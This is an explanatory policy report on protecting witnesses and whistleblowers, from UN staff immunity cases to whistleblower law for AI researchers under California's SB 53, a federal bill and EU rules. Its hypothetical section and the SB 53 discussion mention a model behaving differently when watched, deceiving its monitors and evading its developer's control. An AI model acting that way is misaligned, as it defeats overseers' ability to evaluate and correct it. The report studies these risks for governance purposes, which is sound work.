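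The immunity belongs to the UN, so an official can neither waive her own nor veto a waiver. Under section 20, the Secretary-General must waive it for the sake of justice, but only if doing so would not harm the UN's interests. A witness therefore depends on the Secretary-General's willingness to resist a government that wants to prosecute her. The Security Council decides whether to waive the Secretary-General's own immunity.

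Governments and the UN may disagree about whether an act was official. In 1999 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, considered the case of Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer and UN rapporteur. Companies had sued him for defamation in Malaysia over remarks about the country's courts in a magazine interview. The ICJ advised that he was immune, and that national courts need the most compelling reasons to set aside the Secretary-General's view of whether an act was official.

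Cumaraswamy's case also shows that immunity can apply against a person's own country. The convention denies national delegates immunity from their own state, but sections 18 and 22 make no such exception for officials and experts. A state can still enter a reservation when it joins. The United States did so in 1970, keeping the right to tax and conscript its nationals and permanent residents but leaving intact their immunity for official words and acts.

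### What immunity leaves exposed

A government can do a lot of damage without going to court, and some court cases fall outside the immunity:

- **Passports.** A state can cancel a passport or refuse to renew it. The UN issues its own travel document, but that does not force a country to let its own citizen leave.
- **Security clearances.** A government that withdraws a clearance is using its own discretion over its own secrets. Someone who needs one for her work at home may lose her career there.
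- **The next job.** A ministry can decline to take back a seconded employee, or give her a post with no future. Immunity has no bearing on a promotion that never comes.
- **Family at home.** The convention's protection for dependants mostly concerns immigration and evacuation in a crisis. It gives nothing to a parent or brother whom the police visit.
- **Secrecy laws.** An engineer who once worked on classified projects must still keep those secrets. If she reveals one to investigators, her government can argue that this was never part of her UN job.

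Governments can ignore even the protection against prosecution. In 1979 Poland arrested Alicja Wesołowska, a Polish UN secretary who had stopped in Warsaw on her way to a new post in Mongolia. A court sentenced her to seven years for espionage, and she stayed in prison until 1984. The UN could not establish whether the charges concerned her official work, because Poland would not let UN representatives see her.

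Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids staff to take instructions from governments and obliges governments not to try to influence staff, but it sets no penalty for a government that breaks this obligation.

### The American dismissals of 1952 and 1953

In 1952, a US Senate subcommittee on internal security questioned American UN employees about Communist Party membership and subversive activity. Some refused to answer, citing their right against self-incrimination under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution. Functional immunity gave them little protection because the questions were mostly about their politics rather than their work, and the United States had not yet joined the 1946 convention.

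Three lawyers advised UN Secretary-General Trygve Lie, at his request, that Americans who claimed the privilege against self-incrimination when asked about subversive activities were unsuitable for UN employment. He dismissed the employees who had claimed it. He also let the FBI work inside UN headquarters, where it questioned and fingerprinted American staff. His successor, Dag Hammarskjöld, ended that arrangement in November 1953.

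Twenty-one of those who lost their jobs appealed to the former UN Administrative Tribunal. In August 1953 it ruled for 11 of them, holding that using a constitutional right was not serious misconduct. Staff on temporary contracts mostly lost, because their terms let the Secretary-General end their employment more freely. The tribunal ordered the UN to reinstate four people, but Hammarskjöld refused, so they received compensation instead. The awards totaled $179,420.

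The United States did not want the UN to pay the compensation that the UN Administrative Tribunal had awarded to dismissed staff, and the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ) whether it could refuse. The US and Greece argued that it could, while France, Britain and the Netherlands argued that it could not, according to the newspaper Press' *DISMISSALS BY UN* (1954). The ICJ's *Effects of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954) advised, by nine votes to three, that the Assembly had no right on any ground to withhold the money. The Assembly had created a real court whose judgments bound the UN, so it could not use its control of the budget to avoid them.

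The Assembly paid, but then changed the tribunal's statute so that member states, among others, could seek review of future judgments. The Assembly abolished this route in 1995.

The 1953 rulings concerned questions from a national legislature and did not give UN staff a general right to silence. Staff who refuse to answer the UN's own investigators can still lose their jobs or their pay, as *AAA* and *Brown* show. Lie required his American employees to answer their government's questions or leave. A witness could reasonably want the opposite, and may be willing to talk to the organization if it protects her from her government.

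### Loyalty checks

In January 1953, President Truman ordered loyalty investigations of Americans who worked for the UN or wanted to. A board later assessed the results and advised the organization's head if it found reasonable doubt about someone's loyalty. The head formally decided whether to keep or hire that person, but would have to defy the US government to do so.

At UNESCO, the Director-General did what Washington wanted and let several Americans' fixed-term contracts expire after they refused to appear before the board. In *Duberg* (1955) and related cases, ILOAT ruled against him. It held that the head of an international organization may not help carry out one member state's policy on the loyalty of its citizens, and that refusing to renew a contract for that reason was an abuse of his power. The ICJ upheld the tribunal's jurisdiction in 1956.

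*Duberg* is the best precedent for a witness whose contract is not renewed because her government dislikes what she said. But the UNESCO staff in that case had an unusual advantage, because the Director-General had openly given his reason for not renewing their contracts. If an organization cited budget cuts instead, its decision would be much harder to challenge.

The checks continued for three decades. In *Ozonoff v. Berzak* (1984), a US appeals court held that the government had violated the free speech rights of a doctor who wanted to work for the World Health Organization. The order made him answer for his political associations, which might discourage him from forming them. A federal district court also ruled against the programme in 1986, and the government gave it up because of the court rulings rather than any action by the organizations concerned.

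### Secondment and the Yakimetz case

A secondment is normally based on an agreement between the organization, the employee and her employer at home. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union seconded most of its nationals on the UN staff and expected to decide when they returned.

Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet citizen, joined the UN in 1977 as a translator and later became a programme officer. In February 1983 he applied for asylum in the United States and told the Soviet mission that he was resigning from all his government positions. The UN put him on paid leave and barred him from its premises. His supervisors thought highly of his work and wanted to keep him, and a General Assembly resolution said that staff with five years of good service on fixed-term contracts should receive "every reasonable consideration" for a permanent post. The UN nevertheless let his contract expire that December,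 pointing out that he had been on secondment.

The UN Administrative Tribunal upheld this decision in 1984, with one member dissenting. It held that the UN could not extend a secondment without the government's agreement, and that the Secretary-General had given Yakimetz enough consideration for a permanent post. In its 1987 opinion, the ICJ left the judgment in place by 11 votes to 3. The court said that its role in such reviews was narrow and that it would not replace the tribunal's view of the facts with its own.

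The dissenting judges were more convincing on the facts. The UN had kept a well-regarded employee out of the building for most of his last year, and its letters to him suggested that it thought the end of his secondment settled the matter. The outcome was much the same as if a government could veto a permanent appointment, though neither the tribunal nor the ICJ held that it can.

Organizations can limit this power by checking whether a secondment is real. In *Qiu, Zhou and Yao* (1990), the same tribunal found that three Chinese translators whose government had wanted them back had never been genuinely seconded, and ruled in their favor. Such a check helps staff whose governments merely claim to have lent them, but not an engineer who signed a clear agreement with her ministry. If her testimony embarrasses her superiors there, the ministry can call her home when the agreement ends, and a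 tribunal will see only a secondment that ended on time. A joint AI lab that relied on seconded researchers would have to address this risk in its contracts.

### A UN expert who could not leave home

Romania stopped Dumitru Mazilu from working for the UN by keeping him in the country. In 1985, a UN human rights sub-commission asked Mazilu, a Romanian who sat on it, to write a report on human rights and young people. He missed its 1987 session, and Romania said he had suffered a heart attack. In letters that reached the UN, he wrote that the authorities had refused to let him travel and had forced him to retire from his government post, and that the police were watching him and his family.

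The UN's Economic and Social Council asked the ICJ whether section 22 protected him. Romania argued that experts have immunity only while travelling on a mission, and not in the country where they live. In December 1989 the judges unanimously rejected that view. They held that section 22 covers any expert to whom the UN has given a mission, whether or not he travels, and that he can rely on it against his own state unless that state has made a valid reservation.

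The opinion settled the legal question but did not free Mazilu. The fall of Romania's government in a revolution a week later helped him more. He had already managed to get a report to the UN, which circulated it in July 1989. A witness under this kind of pressure may benefit more from a safe way to send a document than from a favourable ruling two years later.

### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

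The United States has recently put much heavier pressure on the staff of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries people for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. The US is not a member and objects to the court's claim to jurisdiction over Americans and Israelis. In February 2025 President Trump signed an order authorizing sanctions on people who work for the court.

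By August 2026 the US had sanctioned nine of the International Criminal Court's 18 judges, including its president, as well as both deputy prosecutors, the former chief prosecutor and a senior trial lawyer. Just Security's *New International Criminal Court Sanctions and the Threat to U.S. Democracy*, whose author successfully sued over the sanctions order, gives a detailed chronology. Sanctions freeze a person's US assets and forbid Americans to deal with that person. Immunity from legal process does not prevent sanctions, because they are not a legal process against anyone.

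The sanctions also reach well beyond the US, because banks that have American links or handle dollars generally comply, wherever they are. Three of the sanctioned judges sued the Trump administration in June 2026. They say in their complaint that they can no longer book travel or use credit cards, banking services or common online platforms such as Amazon and Google, and that some cannot get health insurance, according to WHTC's *World court judges sue Trump administration over sanctions* (2026).

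The judges also said that the sanctions prevent people from submitting evidence and argument to them. The order makes it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, for Americans to provide "any services" to a sanctioned person. A government can therefore interfere with testimony without approaching the witness, by sanctioning the person who would hear it.

American courts have protected some Americans from the US sanctions order against the International Criminal Court (ICC). In July 2025 a judge in New York held that the order violated the free speech rights of two lawyers who advised the ICC, and permanently barred the government from enforcing it against them. A judge in Maine gave two other Americans temporary protection. Eric Iverson, an American prosecutor at the ICC, sued to keep working on its Darfur cases, and little more than a week later the government gave him a licence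 to continue. These results help the people who sued, but neither court struck down the order.

Foreign staff are in a weaker position, as the case of Francesca Albanese shows. She is a UN rapporteur on the Palestinian territories, a role similar to those Mazilu and Cumaraswamy held, and the US sanctioned her under the same order. UN rules prevented her from suing in her own name, so her husband and her daughter, a US citizen, sued instead. In May 2026 a judge granted them a preliminary injunction, finding that the government was punishing her for what she had said (Bloomberg Law's *UN Rapporteur’s Family Gets Early Relief From Trump Sanctions* (2026)).

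The judge also accepted that the sanctions had irreparably harmed Francesca Albanese's family, who had in effect lost access to the US and suffered interference with their property (Lester, 2026, *US Court grants temporary injunction blocking US ICC sanctions on Francesca Albanese*). But an appeals court suspended the judge's injunction. According to Just Security, two of the appeals judges suggested that the US Constitution might not protect the speech of a foreigner outside the country. If that view prevails, it will probably also weaken any free speech claim by a foreign official at another organization.

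On 9 October 2026 the US sanctioned the International Criminal Court (ICC) itself. The ICC said the measure aimed to intimidate people who work for or cooperate with it. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that the US Treasury also issued licences covering information technology, the court's pension plan and its detainees. Another licence lets the court keep operating for 180 days, to give member states time to address American objections.

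That licence expires on 7 April 2027. On 7 December 2026 the court's 125 member states agreed to create a contact group of up to 11 states to negotiate an end to the sanctions, without adopting American demands to limit the court's powers (The Express Tribune's *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026)). The sanctions on individuals remain in force in the meantime.

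The ICC's staff have suffered this pressure for doing their jobs, even though the court fully supported them. An organization can keep its promise not to retaliate against a witness and still be unable to protect her bank account. It could prepare by paying staff through banks with little exposure to the country applying the pressure, insuring staff itself and holding an emergency fund, but many banks and technology companies would still put their American business first.

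### Private interviews in Iraq

UN weapons inspectors faced a different form of government pressure in 2002 and 2003, when they tried to question Iraqi scientists about weapons programmes. The scientists worked for Iraq rather than the UN, and their government could kill them.

Security Council resolution 1441, adopted on 8 November 2002, required Iraq to give weapons inspectors "immediate, unimpeded, unrestricted, and private access" to anyone they wanted to interview. The inspectors could choose where to hold interviews, exclude Iraqi officials, and take interviewees and their families out of the country. The resolution could not compel Iraqi scientists to speak if they were afraid to.

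By late January 2003, the UN commission inspecting Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and missiles had asked about 11 people for private interviews, and all had refused. Each insisted on having an Iraqi official present or on meeting at the Iraqi office that dealt with the inspectors. Hans Blix, who led the commission, told the Security Council that the interviewees might want evidence that they had said nothing their government disliked. Others later asked to tape their interviews, probably for the same reason. UN rules on staff interviews treat recordings mainly as something for investigators to control, but if a witness fears her government, her own copy may be her best proof that she did not reveal its secrets.

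On 7 March Blix reported that the commission had asked 38 people for private interviews and 10 had accepted its terms. Three had agreed shortly before he visited Baghdad in February, and the other seven during the week before his report, as an American invasion drew near. The timing suggests the Iraqi government, more than the scientists, decided who would talk. If so, the inspectors had reason to doubt even the private interviews. Blix said it was hard to rule out undue influence inside Iraq and that he would soon ask for interviews abroad. The inspectors left before any took place, and the war began on 20 March.

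Interviewing scientists abroad would also have had problems. A scientist could bring his wife and children, but perhaps not his parents or his brothers and their families. Baghdad would also have taken his departure as a sign that he had something to say. Chassang and Padró i Miquel modelled this problem, in which an act that only informants perform identifies them. The inspectors might have reduced it by interviewing a large number of scientists under the same conditions, including many who probably knew nothing.

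American officials treated the refusals as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, told the Security Council in February that Saddam Hussein had threatened scientists who cooperated. The threats may have been real, but the inference was wrong. American-led investigators who searched the country after the invasion reported in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. A scientist with nothing to reveal had almost as much reason to avoid a private interview as one who knew of a hidden laboratory, because the government could not know what either had said. An adverse inference is therefore especially unreliable when the witness fears someone other than the investigator.

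### Governments that press for protection

Governments can also use their funding to protect staff. In 1994 the US Congress withheld part of the American contribution until the UN set up an independent inspector general, and the General Assembly created OIOS that July. Other states also wanted the office, but Congress set a deadline and a financial penalty for missing it.

Congress later attached a similar condition to whistleblower protection. Under a provision in its annual spending laws, the State Department must hold back 15% of the US contribution to a UN body until it reports that the body is meeting certain standards. The body has to publish its audits and apply best practice on protecting whistleblowers. The law specifies that this includes:

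- protection for both internal reports and lawful public disclosures
- fair rules on the burden of proof and on time limits for reporting retaliation
- access to independent adjudication, including external arbitration
- results that eliminate the effects of proven retaliation.

Under a strict reading of the provision, the UN Secretariat would fail on external arbitration, but the State Department has been much more lenient. The department's best-known use of the provision was against the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) in the mid-2010s, after senior staff there accused the Director-General of misconduct and said they had faced retaliation for it. The department reports its findings to congressional committees, and outsiders have no reliable count of how often it has withheld money.

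The sum at WIPO was small: 15% of the US contribution of about 1.1 million Swiss francs a year, or roughly 170,000 francs. Patent fees provide most of the organization's income. The public criticism probably mattered more. WIPO later revised its policy, and in 2018 Cronin and Afifi rated it highly on the handling of complaints. American pressure may have contributed to the revision.

The condition lasts only as long as Congress renews it in each new spending law. Congress included it in the law for 2024 and extended that law's terms to the end of September 2025. The condition's force also depends on the US paying its contributions. In 2025 the US paid nothing towards the UN's regular budget, and an organization that expects no money has little reason to change its rules to secure the last 15%.

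## What protects researchers at AI companies who report safety concerns

Researchers at AI companies work under national employment law, without access to the UN's Ethics Office or tribunals, so their protection depends on where they work, what their job is and whether the danger they report breaks a law. In some ways they are better placed than international civil servants, because a prosecutor can subpoena their employer and an ordinary court can hear their case. But most American employees work "at will", meaning a company can dismiss them without giving a reason unless a specific law forbids it, and until recently no such law dealt with AI.

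### The 2024 disputes at OpenAI

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. He refused, although doing so put at risk nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the company backed down after press coverage, and that the law would have given him little help. OpenAI then released other former employees from the same promise.

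In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them did not involve illegal acts. They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements over safety concerns, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body, and to tolerate open criticism. If that channel failed, they wanted staff to be free to go public.

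Companies have met some of these requests. In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which lets staff report to a manager, the legal or human resources departments, or an anonymous hotline, and forbids retaliation for reports made in good faith. That year, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing dangerous models, provided a narrower channel through which staff could anonymously tell a designated officer that the company was breaking the policy. Anthropic also promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns or from disclosing that the clause existed.

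Anthropic's promise about contracts directly addresses what happened to Kokotajlo. The promises about retaliation are harder to rely on, because the company that makes them also decides whether it has kept them. An employee who thinks the company has broken one needs a law that a court will enforce.

### California's SB 53

California passed the first such law written for AI developers, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), which took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. "Large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million, have extra duties. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, counted only two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI as large.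 The list is probably longer now, because companies have since trained bigger models.

SB 53 protects two groups of employees differently. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the law, including of SB 53 itself. This includes some safety failures, because SB 53 turned several safety practices into legal duties. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An employee who reasonably believes that her company has concealed an incident can therefore report it to the authorities.

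California's AI law protects only "covered employees" when they report a danger that breaks no law. The term means employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI considers this definition unclear. It could cover everyone who works on information security, because the theft of a model can be a critical safety incident, or only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks. Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility.

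The danger also has to be "specific and substantial" and to result from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
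- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

These limits exclude some serious dangers. A model that would help a criminal gang shut down hospitals does not qualify if the gang directs the attack. A model that might cause hundreds of deaths, each in a separate incident, may not qualify either. The threshold of 50 is also hard for a researcher to apply, because she may have good evidence that a model deceives its monitors but no way to estimate how many deaths would result.

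A covered employee can report a catastrophic risk to California's Attorney General, to a federal authority, to someone with authority over her, or to another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem. She does not have to report internally first. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to each person who reports through it, and tell the board about the reports every quarter.

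An employee may use the anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she had "reasonable cause" for that belief. If she reports a sincere but poorly supported worry, and the company works out who she is and dismisses her, she may have no claim even though she used the channel properly.

If an employee sues for retaliation, she must show that her report probably contributed to what the company did to her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. The UN Ethics Office shifts the burden of proof in a similar way, but an employee who sues in court doesn't have to wait for anyone to find a prima facie case. She can win damages and ask the judge to stop the retaliation while the case continues.

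California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer only up to $10,000 for each violation of the state's whistleblower rules, while other violations of SB 53 can cost a large developer up to $1 million. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold takes in $10,000 about every eleven minutes, so any deterrence has to come from the employee's own lawsuit and the publicity around it.

Researchers also cannot be sure what a report would achieve. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger that does not break the law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its conduct. As with UN staff, doubt that a report will change anything may discourage researchers as much as fear of losing their jobs.

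### Contractors and outside evaluators

SB 53's whistleblower rules are part of California's Labor Code, which protects employees, so they exclude independent contractors who test models for AI companies. However, LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period could argue in court that she is an employee. AI companies often hire contractors for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses, so the exclusion affects people who are likely to find problems early.

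Outside evaluators can face retaliation from a company that doesn't employ them. Suppose a researcher works for a non-profit group that tests a model before its release, and she discovers that the AI company published only the favourable results. The Labor Code restrains her employer, the non-profit group, which has little reason to punish her. But the AI company can retaliate by refusing to let the group test its next model, and SB 53 does not forbid that. Her managers may therefore ask her to keep quiet to protect the group's access.

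Narrow definitions of this kind have defeated many claims before. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of public companies who reported fraud against shareholders. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the US Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court held in 2014 that it also covered employees of a public company's contractors.

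### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, who had objected to those dismissals, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025 with support from both parties. Congress had not passed the bill (S.1792 in the Senate and H.R.3460 in the House) as of 20 August 2026. If it does not do so before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide. They could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. They could report to a manager, a regulator, the Attorney General or any member of Congress. The bill would also protect people who testify or assist in an investigation, even if they did not make the original report.

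An employee would need to show only that her disclosure contributed to the retaliation. If she won, she could get her job back, with double back pay, interest and compensation. A company could not override these rights through an employment contract, a confidentiality agreement or a compulsory arbitration clause.

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want several changes. Their most important objection is that it protects someone who reports a danger only if the company failed "to appropriately respond" to it. The whistleblower would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and the bill does not define an appropriate response. A company that had held two meetings and commissioned a review could argue that it had responded appropriately and that the whistleblower therefore had no protection.

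Gitau and colleagues also point out that the bill does not cover violations of state law, although most American AI legislation comes from the states. A researcher who reported a breach of SB 53 would have to rely on California's law. The bill also leaves out many employees of outside evaluators. Gitau and colleagues would extend it to anyone who gets access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. That would be a better test than employment, because protection would depend on what the person could see.

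Two further gaps matter especially at AI companies. Much of a researcher's pay can be unvested equity, and courts have not settled whether back pay includes it. Many researchers also depend on their employer for a visa, which the bill does not protect, so such a researcher may have to leave the country after being dismissed, before a court hears her claim.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act will require large AI developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The act has no whistleblower rules, so staff in New York depend on the state's general labour law for protection.

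New York's labour law protects employees and individual contractors who tell a supervisor or a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken a law. According to LawAI, significant harm to a single person can be enough. As a result, a product engineer in New York can report some dangers with legal protection that her colleague in San Francisco lacks.

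In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive began to cover breaches of the AI Act on 2 August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, trainees, shareholders and people who work for suppliers and subcontractors. It also forbids retaliation against an organization that the whistleblower works for, so an AI company that cut off a testing group because of a report by one of the group's evaluators could be breaking the law. The directive also protects the whistleblower's relatives and colleagues if they could suffer retaliation at work. California's SB 53 has no equivalent protection, which matters in a region where couples often both work in AI.

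The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, opened an online reporting channel in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model's developer can report suspected breaches in any official EU language and in any format. They can stay anonymous and use a secure inbox to answer the office's questions and follow their report's progress. For about the first eight months, people who used the channel to report breaches of the AI Act could not count on the directive's protection.

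The AI Office can investigate the developer, but it cannot reinstate a researcher who has been dismissed. She must seek reinstatement from a national court in the country where she works. A researcher in California can send the office a report, but she would find it hard to use European law against an American employer that dismissed her under an American contract.

| | SB 53 | Federal bill | New York labour law | EU directive |
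|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, for the AI Act since August 2026 |
| Danger that breaks no law | Only a catastrophic risk, and only for covered employees | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Yes | Only if it defeats the purpose of EU law |
| Individual contractors | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Employees of outside evaluators | No | Mostly not | Probably not | Yes |
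| Telling the public | No | No | No | In some cases |

### A danger that breaks no law

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco believes her company's new model is unsafe but cannot name a law that anyone has broken. In her tests, the model behaved differently when it could detect that someone was watching. It passed every evaluation the company's framework requires, and the managers who read her memo decided to release it.

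Suppose a researcher on a company's safety team finds that a model acts differently under observation. She is probably a covered employee under SB 53 and can report her concern to the Attorney General if she has reasonable cause to believe that the behaviour creates a specific and substantial danger on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Her company would answer that the behaviour has not hurt anyone and that her account of how it could lead to a catastrophe is speculation. She might win that argument, but she would have to risk her job before finding out.

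If she works on the product instead, SB 53 does not protect her for reporting the danger itself. Her best option is to look for a false statement by the company. If her company is a large developer and has said publicly that the model showed no sign of deceiving its monitors, her results suggest that the statement is misleading, and any employee can report that. This is an indirect way to raise a safety concern, and it gives companies a reason to publish less, because vague descriptions of their tests leave staff fewer statements to contradict.

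Researchers also risk liability for revealing trade secrets. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A researcher who reports a danger that breaks no law, and attaches the test results, may not be protected. She would be safer describing what she found and letting the authorities demand the data.

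A researcher in Paris has a simpler case. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so releasing a model with a serious unaddressed danger may itself be a breach. The directive covers reports of such a breach, and of conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules without formally violating them. She needs reasonable grounds to believe her information is true, but does not have to estimate casualties. She may go public if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

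American researchers may have one more federal protection. Since 2013, as Gitau and colleagues mention, a law has protected employees of federal contractors who report wrongdoing. It also protects those who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An AI company that sells its models to federal agencies is a federal contractor, so some of its staff may already have part of the protection the bill would give them. The company would probably argue that the danger must be related to the government contract.

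Unlike the UN policy, most of these laws protect some people who object to a lawful decision because they think it is dangerous, but none protects a researcher who simply thinks her company is moving too fast.

### Departures and dismissals in 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly, and that they were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that more than 100 million people saw his posts overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

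He described no retaliation to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first equity would have vested. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried about where the pressure to race would lead. If he had stayed and Anthropic had dismissed him for the posts, SB 53 would probably not have protected him, because he told the public instead of an authority or a manager and was describing the direction of the whole industry.

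Anthropic did not immediately comment, but Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that Coxon was correct, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. Coxon called this "a substantial step" in an interview with ABC News (*Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace*, 2026).

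Hubinger's post is some evidence that Anthropic tolerates frank criticism, at least from a senior scientist who also says the company is trying its best. A junior researcher with a specific complaint about a manager would take a different kind of risk.

David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company after three and a half years. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next with too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Robinson told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the company's "culture is broken". A whistleblower law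 can do little about that complaint because it doesn't identify a specific decision that a regulator could investigate.

Within days of Robinson's essay, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". The three had accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Huo's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers also argued that their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns, which OpenAI disputed in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

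The UN gave similar reasons for dismissing Emma Reilly and Ernest Hunt, and its tribunals accepted those reasons. Under SB 53, the outcome would depend on what the three researchers had said and to whom. If they had reported a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law to their managers, the report would be protected even if they later broke a confidentiality rule. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired them for breaking the rule alone, and a judge would look at how it had treated other people who handled information in the same way. If they had only criticized the company in general terms, the burden of proof would not shift to OpenAI.

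An earlier dismissal at OpenAI shows why that burden matters. In January 2026 the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to her objections. Sayidali and colleagues remark that almost nobody can prove that such a firing was retaliation. Gitau and colleagues propose that courts should presume retaliation when an employer acts against someone within 90 days of their report, unless the employer can show otherwise. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to show that the firing was not retaliation, provided that her objections counted as protected reports.

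### Classified and export-controlled evidence

Some of the most worrying evidence may be classified. A researcher who tests a model for a classified government project commits a crime if she gives the results to anyone not authorized to receive them, however dangerous the model is. California's Attorney General has no automatic right to see them, so SB 53's main outside channel is of little use to her. SB 53 also excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

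A researcher on a classified government project would have to use the federal channels for classified information, such as an agency's inspector general or, for intelligence work, the congressional intelligence committees. These can work, but the officials who receive her report are part of the government that commissioned the project. The government can also withdraw her security clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the board that reviews dismissals of federal employees could not examine the reasons for denying a clearance. A researcher who loses her clearance may be unable to do her job, which gives her employer a seemingly neutral reason to dismiss her.

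European law has the same gap, because the Whistleblower Directive leaves national rules on classified information in place.

Export controls can limit what a researcher reports even when nothing is classified. American rules restrict the transfer of certain technology to foreigners, and showing it to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export. A researcher who sent controlled technical details to the EU's AI Office might need a licence from the US government, and would have to explain why she wanted one. She can reduce the risk by describing the danger without those details, for example by reporting that a model failed a particular safety test but leaving out the model's design. The office could then use its powers under the AI Act to ask the developer for the rest.

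## Rules for staff testimony in a joint international AI lab

Most of these laws would not cover researchers at a joint AI lab. If the lab had the UN's immunities, a researcher it dismissed could not sue it in a Californian or French court. Her protection would have to come from the lab's own rules and the treaty that created it.

### Proposals for a joint lab and for verification

People often call a joint international AI lab a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory that a group of mostly European states runs near Geneva. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes three versions. One would train frontier models, another would apply AI to public goods such as clean energy, and a third would study how to understand and control AI systems. The discussion is mainly about costs, technical goals and who should get access to the lab's model.

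*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes making a joint lab the only institution in the world allowed to build advanced AI. Testifying would then be riskier for staff, because a researcher whom the lab dismissed could not legally do the same work anywhere else.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways for states to check that others are following agreed rules. Three use technology in or around AI chips, and three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. The methods that rely on people could start soon because they need no new technology. It is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and whether they would lie to hide it.

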